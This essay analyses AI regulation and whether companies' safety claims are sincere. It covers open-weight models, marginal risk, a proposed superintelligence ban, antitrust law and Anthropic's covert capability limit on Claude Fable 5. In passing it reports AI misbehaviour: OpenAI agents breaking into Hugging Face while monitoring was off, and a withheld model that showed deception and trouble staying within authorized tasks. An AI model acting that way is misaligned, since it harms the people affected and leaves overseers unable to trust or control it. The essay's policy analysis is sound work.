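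Testing would burden Anthropic too, though perhaps less than its open rivals. A company that keeps its model closed can block dangerous requests with filters that run outside the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters, so it could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes. That would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk.

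The evidence about motive doesn't establish a pretext. Anthropic publicly opposed the measure that would most obviously have shielded it from Chinese competition. This counts only slightly in its favor, because 77 organizations had already signed the letter by then, according to the trade site PPC Land, and Anthropic risked little by rejecting an unpopular ban. Amodei had also described the same two fears in an essay six months earlier, so he didn't invent them in response to Kimi K3, although Anthropic was already selling closed models when he wrote it.

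The proposed ban on Chinese models is a poor response to both of the dangers Amodei describes. It might somewhat reduce what Chinese developers earn from selling online access to their models, but attackers worldwide could still get the weights. If officials fear hidden flaws in Chinese models, they could keep those models out of military and other sensitive systems without stopping ordinary businesses from using them. The ban's purpose is harder to judge, because officials disagreed and gave different reasons. Bessent's reason was openly to protect American companies. If the government later defended a ban purely as a safety measure, his remarks would be relevant evidence.

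### Marginal risk

Critics of limits on open models often argue that the models add little to what people can do already. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, makes this argument more precise. It focuses on *marginal risk*, the harm that open models add beyond what people could do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. To assess it, an analyst has to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, show what risk an open model adds, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state her assumptions. The paper found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

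Suppose 2% of the people who attempt a certain attack succeed with existing tools, and 3% would succeed with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, which is a 50% increase in the success rate. Critics exaggerate that risk if they blame the model for the full 3%, and defenders ignore it if they say the attack was possible anyway.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what it is compared with. If ten developers release models one after another and each model adds one percentage point to the success rate, each developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little, even though together they raised the rate from 2% to 12%. A regulator should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of the ten came out.

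Anthropic itself used a marginal-risk argument in June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on two of its models. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce a rule about users' nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It called the controls disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The Next Web noted that the letter made the same case in July.

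The comparison is good but incomplete. Anthropic could respond to the order by switching its models off, but nobody could have done that with Kimi K3.

Later evidence has weakened the 2024 finding without reversing it. Kapoor and colleagues were writing about much less capable models. The break-in at Hugging Face has since shown what capable agents can do, but it doesn't show how much risk open release adds.

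Open models are also not far behind closed ones. Kimi K3 approached the American frontier. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring Chinese models, many of them open-weight, to within "a few months" of that frontier. Masnick expected distilled models to stay "at least a decent period behind", because their developers need access to the stronger model and then time to train their own.

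A short gap between closed and open models supports both sides. An open model then seldom gives people an ability that no public model had before, but it mostly gives them the same ability without supervision. A closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. If an open model catches up in three months, those safeguards hold back a determined attacker for only about three months.

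The gap also gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on the threat. If a closed model finds flaws in a program and programmers need two months to fix them, a three-month lead is enough. The same lead would help less in biology. Amodei warned that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The letter's signatories argued that open models help defenders. They may well be right about software, but that doesn't show they are right about viruses, and Amodei wants tests to settle the question. Marginal risk should therefore be estimated separately for each threat, because a single verdict on open models would hide these differences.

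### Releases that nobody can undo

The tests of necessity described earlier usually favor remedies after the fact. Massachusetts, for example, lost its case over abortion clinics partly because it hadn't prosecuted people who blocked the doors. Supporters of limits on open weights reply that no such remedy exists for a dangerous release:

1. An alternative counts only if it would prevent a substantial part of the harm.
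2. Remedies after a release work by withdrawing the product or by punishing whoever misused it.
3. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied, and an attacker may be anonymous, abroad or dead.
4. The only effective time to act on the model is therefore before its release.

The third step is solid, and the industry letter nearly concedes it. The second is too narrow, because people can also protect the targets. Programmers can fix software, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests. These defenses might prevent much of the harm from a bad release, though they work better against some threats than others.

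The conclusion is a reason to test a model before its release, which is a much smaller burden than the ban people sometimes want it to support. If a two-month test finds no danger, users have waited two months, but if it finds a serious one, it can prevent a release that no later order could undo. Sunstein recommended this kind of option for irreversible harms. The testers would also have to try retraining the model, since a user with the weights may be able to restore an ability that the developer trained away.

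The argument works against banning a model whose weights are already public. Attackers would keep their copies whatever Congress did, so a ban on American use would mainly take the model away from people who obey the law.

Mandatory testing before release is the best-fitting of these measures, as long as it covers only very capable models and holds open and closed ones to the same standard. Its main weakness is that, as Amodei concedes, it would have to be global to be effective, and even China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Without that cooperation, an American rule would delay American open models while Chinese developers, who already lead in this category, released theirs untested.

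### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure on September 23, 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

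The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which lists six such traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

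If a system had any one of these traits, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even internally. Intentional or reckless violations would be crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, argues that this would outlaw today's frontier models. His best evidence is that the sponsors themselves wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. He also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. Both claims can be true, since a program that only reads X-rays has none of the listed traits.

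The sponsors think today's models can already do harm, and if they are right, covering those models isn't a flaw in the bill. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. It noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach and that people had recently used AI to create new viruses. It also quoted promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind. Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more powerful.

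Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak, because governments restrict explosives for what they could do.

The traits have no clear threshold, which is the main problem with the fit. A chatbot that can play a swindler in a detective story can deceive humans in some sense. A coding assistant that saves a researcher two hours a day accelerates AI research, and a prosecutor and a jury would have to decide whether it does so "greatly". The phrase "could lead to" makes the boundary even vaguer. People who have to obey the law need to know where it begins, because they could face 20 years in prison for breaking it.

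The ban on possession would also use criminal law to settle the dispute over open-weight models. If an open-weight model had a banned trait, everyone who kept a copy would possess a banned system, including a university that downloaded it to study its safety. The model would still be easy to get abroad.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The same bill offers a narrower measure, because the department it would create could refuse to approve any system it thought nobody could control. The permanent ban mainly adds protection against a department that is careless or captured by the industry. That protection has some value when the possible harm is catastrophic, but legislators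 could get much of it by writing a few precise prohibitions, for example on a model that resists being shut down in a published test.

Even the pause needs revision, because it would last until the department had established its rules, and no one could be sure when that would happen. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty.

Sanders's bill shows little sign of a hidden aim. He says openly that he doesn't want "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" to decide humanity's future, a motive some readers will dislike. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. They did so even though it could end their own work.

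In November, Casar also called for a narrower "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same, and said it might attract Republicans. This is only mild evidence that the new department isn't what he mainly wants, because the full bill has little chance in a Republican Congress and he would need something smaller whatever his motives. When the interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work, Casar pointed to the original bill, which uses the term once and never defines it.

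### Who gains from a slower frontier?

Amodei's own proposal of September 2026 was milder. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and common limits on the pace of progress. Other executives were also asking for rules. Cappelletti lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI alongside him among the industry leaders at odds with President Trump over government oversight.

Matthew Petti argued in Reason that such proposals would keep AI in the hands of a monopoly. Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on what it limits. In a hypothetical case, the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, a challenger's best scores 80, and the challenger could gain at least 10 points a year without limits.

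| | Leader | Challenger | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| In two years, if nobody may exceed 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| In two years, if nobody may gain more than 5 points a year | 110 | 90 | 20 |

A ceiling on ability removes the leader's advantage, while a limit on everyone's speed preserves it. A company that wanted a slowdown for commercial reasons would therefore favor the speed limit and resist the ceiling. A company that mainly feared dangerous abilities should accept a ceiling, or at least a speed limit that applied only near the frontier and let smaller companies catch up. Critics could ask Amodei which of these he would accept, and they would learn more from his answer than from Anthropic's accounts.

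A company can have innocent reasons for wanting a common limit instead of slowing down alone. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors didn't, frontier development would continue and Anthropic would have less influence over it. Competitors who privately agreed to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, so asking the government to take part isn't suspicious in itself.

The benefit to Anthropic would also depend on its other proposals. A slowdown that bound only American companies would let Chinese developers, who are a few months behind, overtake them. Combined with strict chip controls, it might leave Anthropic safely near the top. An opponent could reasonably see this combination as a commercial strategy, but someone who sincerely feared both a reckless race and a Chinese victory would want the same two measures, so supporting both doesn't reveal the motive. Amodei's interest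 in such cooperation in 2017, before he founded Anthropic, is better evidence, and it favors sincerity.

It is unclear how well the evidence supports his proposal. Slowing down helps if people use the extra time to make models safer, but otherwise it may do nothing. The evidence better supports using outside evaluators. In the Hugging Face case, the danger arose during internal tests that no outsider was watching, and evaluators with access could have asked why OpenAI's monitoring was off. They would need the power to publish their findings, or the companies could present their involvement as an endorsement.

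### Upstream limits and secret research

Limits on chips, models and users act at different points in the chain from chip designers to end users. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), divides this chain into seven stages. One of its principles is that interventions become blunter further upstream.

The reason is mostly a lack of information. A chip manufacturer can't tell whether its customer will train a model to find tumors or to write malware. A model's developer knows what the model can do, and the company running a chatbot can see that a particular user has asked for malware. A rule at that stage can stop that user without affecting anyone else. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that restricting offensive capabilities may degrade beneficial ones, which is likely wherever both depend on the same skill.

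Upstream limits are blunt, but they are easier to enforce than limits on use, because advanced chips have few makers and AI has hundreds of millions of users. Open weights also make downstream enforcement harder, since no company sees the requests when someone runs a model on their own computer. The case for acting upstream is therefore better for open models than for closed ones. It is also better for testing a model than for rationing all the chips that anyone might use to train it.

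Restricting research is blunter than any of this. A government might classify AI research, as the United States did with the design of nuclear weapons, and forbid scientists to publish it. Critics can object that this would be a *prior restraint*, an order that prevents speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientific paper is protected speech, even if it is about algorithms.
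2. Classifying a private researcher's work would forbid her to publish it before it had harmed anyone.
3. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. When the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart looked for "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" and couldn't be sure of it.
4. The government could rarely show this about a paper on training AI models.

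The second step usually doesn't cover people who work on secret government projects, because they have agreed to keep the results secret. The argument is therefore strongest for universities and companies working with their own money.

Supporters of secrecy have a precedent too. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used no classified documents. The judge feared that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. People now make the same argument about open weights, that the harm could be irreversible. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

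The case for classifying AI research is weaker than the case for classifying hydrogen bomb designs, which have essentially one use. A better training method may improve a model's knowledge of medicine, law and viruses all at once, so classifying it would keep it from hospitals as well as attackers. Petti adds that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of an understanding of AI and of the means to defend against it. A much narrower restriction would be to ask researchers to withhold only specific hazardous details, such as laboratory instructions that a model produced during a test.

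A general classification rule would therefore be poorly matched to the danger, and its purpose would be unusually hard to check. Secrecy would hide the research that officials called dangerous, and perhaps their reasons, so critics couldn't tell a sincere order from one meant to protect a favored contractor. If a government still wanted to classify a particular result, a judge with security clearance and an independent technical adviser should examine it promptly, and officials should bear the burden of proof.

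## Limits that AI companies impose in the name of safety

The First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. Users could therefore invoke it to challenge a US government order that chatbots give worse answers about AI research, but not to challenge Anthropic when it made one of its own models do this in June 2026. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a maker of conservative videos complained that YouTube had hidden dozens of its videos from people browsing in Restricted Mode. The Ninth Circuit ruled that YouTube is a private forum, however many people rely on it. The Constitution may even protect a company's limits, since judges who treat a chatbot's output as speech could treat the company's decisions about that output as editorial choices. The Constitution helps users mainly when an official has coerced the company into restricting them.

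Users can normally leave a company whose limits they dislike, but this protects them poorly if they don't know about a limit or have no comparable alternative. Consumer law deals with some hidden limits. In 2019 AT&T agreed to pay $60 million to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, alleging that it had slowed the data of customers on "unlimited" plans without adequately telling them. Competition law protects some customers who have no alternative, and that protection sometimes depends on whether the company could have reached its goal in a less restrictive way.

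### The rule of reason

American judges assess most agreements that restrain competition under the *rule of reason*. The challenger must first prove that the restraint substantially harms competition. The company must then offer a *procompetitive* reason for it, for example that it makes the company's product better. If the company does, the challenger can still win by showing that the company could reasonably get the same benefit with less harm to competition.

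The Supreme Court applied these steps to college sports in *NCAA v. Alston* in 2021. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) defended its limits on what colleges could give athletes by saying that fans valued college sports because the players were amateurs. The trial judge accepted part of this and left the limits on ordinary pay in place. But she struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as laptops and graduate scholarships, because fans were unlikely to confuse these with a professional's salary. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that antitrust law doesn't require businesses to use "anything like the least restrictive means" and that judges shouldn't punish a company for missing a slightly better option, but the NCAA lost because its rules were much stricter than its reason required.

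An AI company might have more trouble with the second step than with the third. In the 1970s a national society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. If leading AI companies agreed to stop helping outsiders build AI because a race would be dangerous, they would be making nearly the same argument. They could instead argue that the agreement improves their products, but few customers want a model that won't help them.

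The rule of reason also mainly covers agreements. A company acting alone can usually choose what to sell and to whom unless it has monopoly power, and it would be hard to call Anthropic a monopolist when it competes with OpenAI and Google. So Anthropic's critics can use the rule to ask some good questions, but it probably doesn't give them grounds for a lawsuit.

### Security and the iPhone

Apple lets most iPhone users install apps only from its own App Store, where it reviews each app and charges up to 30% on digital sales. In 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to Fortnite to avoid the commission. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

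In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit largely sided with Apple, which said that its closed app store protected people from malware and fraud. The judges counted this as a procompetitive reason because it distinguished iPhones from the more open Android phones and let buyers choose between the two approaches. They also required the reason to be "nonpretextual", and they accepted that it was, although Apple made a lot of money from the arrangement.

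Epic proposed Apple's own policy for Mac computers as an alternative. Apple scans Mac apps for malware but lets people download them from anywhere. Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, an alternative has to be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more. The judges thought automated scans would miss scams that a human reviewer might catch. Epic replied that Apple could add human review, but Epic hadn't shown how Apple would then be paid for developers' use of its technology.

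The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the large platforms that regulators have designated, to open their devices to other app stores. A gatekeeper may still take measures to protect a device's integrity, but only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. The law's preamble adds that the gatekeeper should show that no less restrictive means exist.

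Since March 2024, people in the EU have been able to install other app stores on their iPhones. Apple checks the apps in those stores with automated scans and some human review. Epic couldn't prove in California that a similar system would work. Apple says this is less safe than its closed store, and it may be right, because the check covers fewer kinds of problems. But Apple had to build the system once European law stopped requiring challengers to prove that it would work.

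The Digital Markets Act covers services such as operating systems, search engines and virtual assistants, but doesn't list AI models as a category. Its rule that the company bears the burden of proof would work well for AI models too, because a company, like the school board in *Mt. Healthy*, knows its own reasons best.

The Apple litigation also produced unusually direct evidence that a safety warning served another purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ordered Apple to let developers direct users to cheaper ways to pay outside the app. Apple then showed users a warning screen before they left. In April 2025 she held Apple in contempt, citing an internal message in which an employee recommended the words "external website" because they sounded scary, "so execs will love it". A neutral warning would have been easy to defend, since people do sometimes encounter fraud on unfamiliar sites.

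### A limit that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, on June 9, 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours researchers were protesting about one paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the company's description of the model's tests and safeguards.

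When Fable 5 flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it openly passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For requests for help with "frontier LLM development" (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots), Anthropic originally wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted at length in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's examples of such work were building the systems that prepare and run a model's training, and designing AI chips. Fable would keep answering these requests, but less well. To weaken the answers, Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with a "steering vector", or change the model's behavior with a small amount of extra training.

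Anthropic told the public that the limit existed but didn't tell users when it affected them. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so it could affect a large share of a few organizations' requests. Assuming they received all of the weakened answers, the limit would affect 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, but only 1% if they sent 3%. The secrecy also affected people whom the safeguard never flagged, because anyone who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether it was deliberate.

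Several critics alleged a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on people who build AI to study cancer. Anthropic said its safeguard narrowly targeted frontier development, so it should have affected such work only by mistake, but users had no way to find out whether it had.

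Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China. In the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs create new hurdles*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the curbs might make it "nearly impossible" for Chinese developers to use the model to speed up development of their own.

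Anthropic gave way within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company kept the limit but made it visible:

| | At launch | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers it, but less well | Opus 4.8 answers it, or Anthropic's developer interface refuses it |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the category of the refusal |
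| Mistaken flags | Very few, by Anthropic's account | More, at least at first |

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand users probing it for weaknesses, and that a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. This is plausible, since attackers can see whether each attempt has worked against a visible filter. But it amounts to saying that secrecy let Anthropic launch faster. Anthropic was already using visible safeguards for biology, where a successful attacker could do far more damage.

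### Safety, competition or both

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 traces the limit to a worry the company had published four months earlier, in its February *Risk Report* (2026), that it might be helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company also conceded that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. A slower pace would give researchers more time to study models and governments more time to adapt. A faster one might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian governments, or bring powerful AI before the hardware to run it becomes extremely plentiful.

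That account is honest about a hard question, but it is a weak basis for secretly giving customers worse answers. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was much less capable than its own engineers and hadn't doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. A rival with weaker staff might gain more from the model, but Anthropic offered no estimate of how much.

The limit only loosely matches the stated harm. The danger comes from developers without good safeguards, but the limit applied to anyone whose request looked like frontier development, even a company with better safeguards than Anthropic's. It did not apply to Anthropic's own research, which is what Howard complained about.

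The evidence supports both motives. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and in one system card heading the company called the first version "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic had also confidentially filed for its share offering just over a week before the launch. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible filter, as it did for its other safeguards, and saw "market entrenchment tactics". But the February report shows that the worry predated the launch. Anthropic also disclosed the limit itself, when a company hiding a commercial aim could have said nothing and probably gone unnoticed for a while.

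The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributed the motive to "a little from column A, a little from column B". It considered the limit legitimate either way, but the secrecy a serious mistake. Mixed motives are the most likely explanation, though they are harder to separate here than in most cases. Anthropic argues in its risk report that it can best reduce the dangers of AI by remaining one of the most capable developers. Someone who believes this can sincerely regard almost any handicap on a competitor as a safety measure, so sincerity alone should not decide whether a limit is legitimate.

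Critics could ask Anthropic to let other developers use Fable for frontier work if an independent auditor confirmed that their safeguards were as good as its own. If Anthropic feared only careless developers, it should favor this in principle. If it still refused and couldn't explain what risk remained, a commercial motive would look much more likely.

Anthropic has since taken a similar approach to biology. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic promised vetted researchers a way to access the blocked subjects. By September it had a verification program for life scientists, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. A similar program for university AI researchers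 would be an obvious alternative to limiting all of them.

### Protective technology as a shield against regulation

Critics also suspect companies of adopting safeguards to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that technologies which companies present as protecting the public can also help those companies escape existing laws or prevent new ones. The paper builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that the designers of file-sharing programs such as Napster had used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished *avoidance*, which makes a law harder to apply, from *change*, which influences what the law will be. He associated change mainly with lobbying, but Yew and Judge think technology can also influence future law.

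Their method is to compare how companies describe a technology with what it does for them legally. They apply it to six cases, using company announcements, submissions to governments and earlier research:

| Technology | How companies present it | How it can help against regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption | Privacy and security | Companies can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data |
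| Decentralized training | Privacy and shared benefits | A company that never holds the data can say it has nothing to show regulators |
| Synthetic data | Less bias, more privacy | It may not need the consent or credit that real people's data and works do |
| Open-source models | Innovation | Supporters can ask for exemptions |
| Safety evaluations | A rigorous but young science | Companies can argue that it is too early for binding rules |
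| Automated alignment | Models that supervise models | It hides human labor and blurs who is liable |

In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to check whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. The encryption kept each company's raw data hidden from the other, but it also allowed Google to track purchases it couldn't otherwise see. In 2021 Google told EU legislators that privacy technologies could prevent it from giving regulators the access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required.

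The evidence on safety evaluations is more ambiguous. OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2024 both called the science of evaluating AI "nascent", and Amodei gave this as a reason to avoid overly prescriptive laws. Yew and Judge argue that companies reason in a circle, citing rigorous tests to justify voluntary commitments and then citing the immaturity of those tests to oppose mandatory ones. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's caution but too crude to write into law. Evaluations also haven't reliably prevented regulation. The EU AI Act made them compulsory for the most advanced models, and Anthropic supported SB 53, a later California law on frontier AI.

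The paper shows that companies can benefit legally from protective technology and that some have asked for such benefits. It can't show that they adopted the technology for that reason, and Yew and Judge don't claim that it does. They note that calling an argument pretextual can depend on intentions, whereas they aim to expose the gap between a technology's public description and its legal function. They also leave open whether the technologies work. They chose cases that illustrate the pattern and didn't compare them with safeguards that made regulation stricter, so the paper can't show how common the pattern is. Internal documents would be better evidence of intent, as would a company's behavior when protection and legal advantage conflict, for example if it dropped a privacy technology as soon as regulators decided that the law applied anyway.

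### When restraint costs the company money

A company loses relatively little by limiting its customers and competitors, so giving up its own revenue or progress is better evidence that it takes a danger seriously.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI withheld one model and paused work on others. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September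 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

An expensive act is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to do it. Suppose a company that is afraid of its model would shelve it 80% of the time, and a company that cares only about its business would do so 40% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of company equally likely should be 67% sure, after the model is shelved, that the company was afraid of it. If the company that cares only about its business would shelve the model 70% of the time, they should be only 53% sure.

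There is reason to think a purely commercial company would often have done what OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a second incident would have badly hurt its reputation. A record of caution would also help it defend itself in lawsuits and respond to legislators who wanted stricter rules. The model's faults were bad for business too, because companies don't want to buy an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI might therefore have held it back as an ordinary defective product.

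Restraint that comes from these motives can still be real. Courts hold companies liable partly to make them careful even when conscience doesn't, and the public gets the same protection from a model withheld for fear of a lawsuit as from one withheld out of conscience. The motive matters more for predicting what a company will do when nobody is watching. OpenAI's record of unobserved conduct is worse, since it had left its monitoring off during the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company would provide more persuasive evidence if it held back a model that customers would have loved, in response to a danger that outsiders hadn't yet heard of.

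A company's sacrifice for one safety measure is also weak evidence that another measure is sincere. OpenAI's pause is some evidence that the company fears losing control of its models, but the pause wouldn't prove that a limit on its competitors was sincere. Fable 5's hidden limit was hardly a sacrifice, because it affected a tiny share of Anthropic's traffic and burdened people who might become the company's rivals.

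### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can't read executives' minds or, usually, their emails. A few disclosures would still make a company's safety reasons much easier to check.

The simplest measure is to tell users when a safeguard has changed an answer. They can then rephrase the question, use another model or complain, and many complaints about one subject show that a limit is too broad. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post. An AI company can notify users without helping attackers much if it names the category of the problem but not the exact trigger, as Anthropic's developer interface now does.

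A company should also say whether it follows its own limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested its models. It can be reasonable to have different rules for insiders, because somebody has to test a model without its filters. But a company that calls a use too dangerous for others should explain what makes its own use safer. For frontier research, Anthropic could publish how much its staff rely on the unrestricted model, and give outside safety researchers comparable access under similar supervision.

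Thresholds are most useful if the company publishes them before it runs the tests. If OpenAI released the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with the scores of that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, people could see whether the second model was safer or the standard had changed. To judge a filter, people need to know how much misuse it catches and how many harmless requests it blocks. When Fable 5 returned in July after the US export controls, its new filter stopped over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted the controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure isn't enough to judge the filter, because one that blocked every request would score 100%.

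Some evidence has to stay confidential, but a company can show it to a reviewer who is free to disagree in public. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material about the risk that its models could automate research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. A company that only wanted an endorsement would have had reason to avoid such a reviewer.

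Appeals give users a way to correct mistakes and help outsiders judge whether a limit blocks the right requests. A researcher whom Fable 5 wrongly flags could ask a person to review the request, and Anthropic could publish the share of appeals that succeed in each category. That share would overstate the filter's error rate, because people with good cases appeal more often, so Anthropic should also have someone review a random sample of flagged requests. If most of the flagged AI researchers were academics and very few were building rival models, Anthropic would have to narrow the filter or give a better reason for keeping it.
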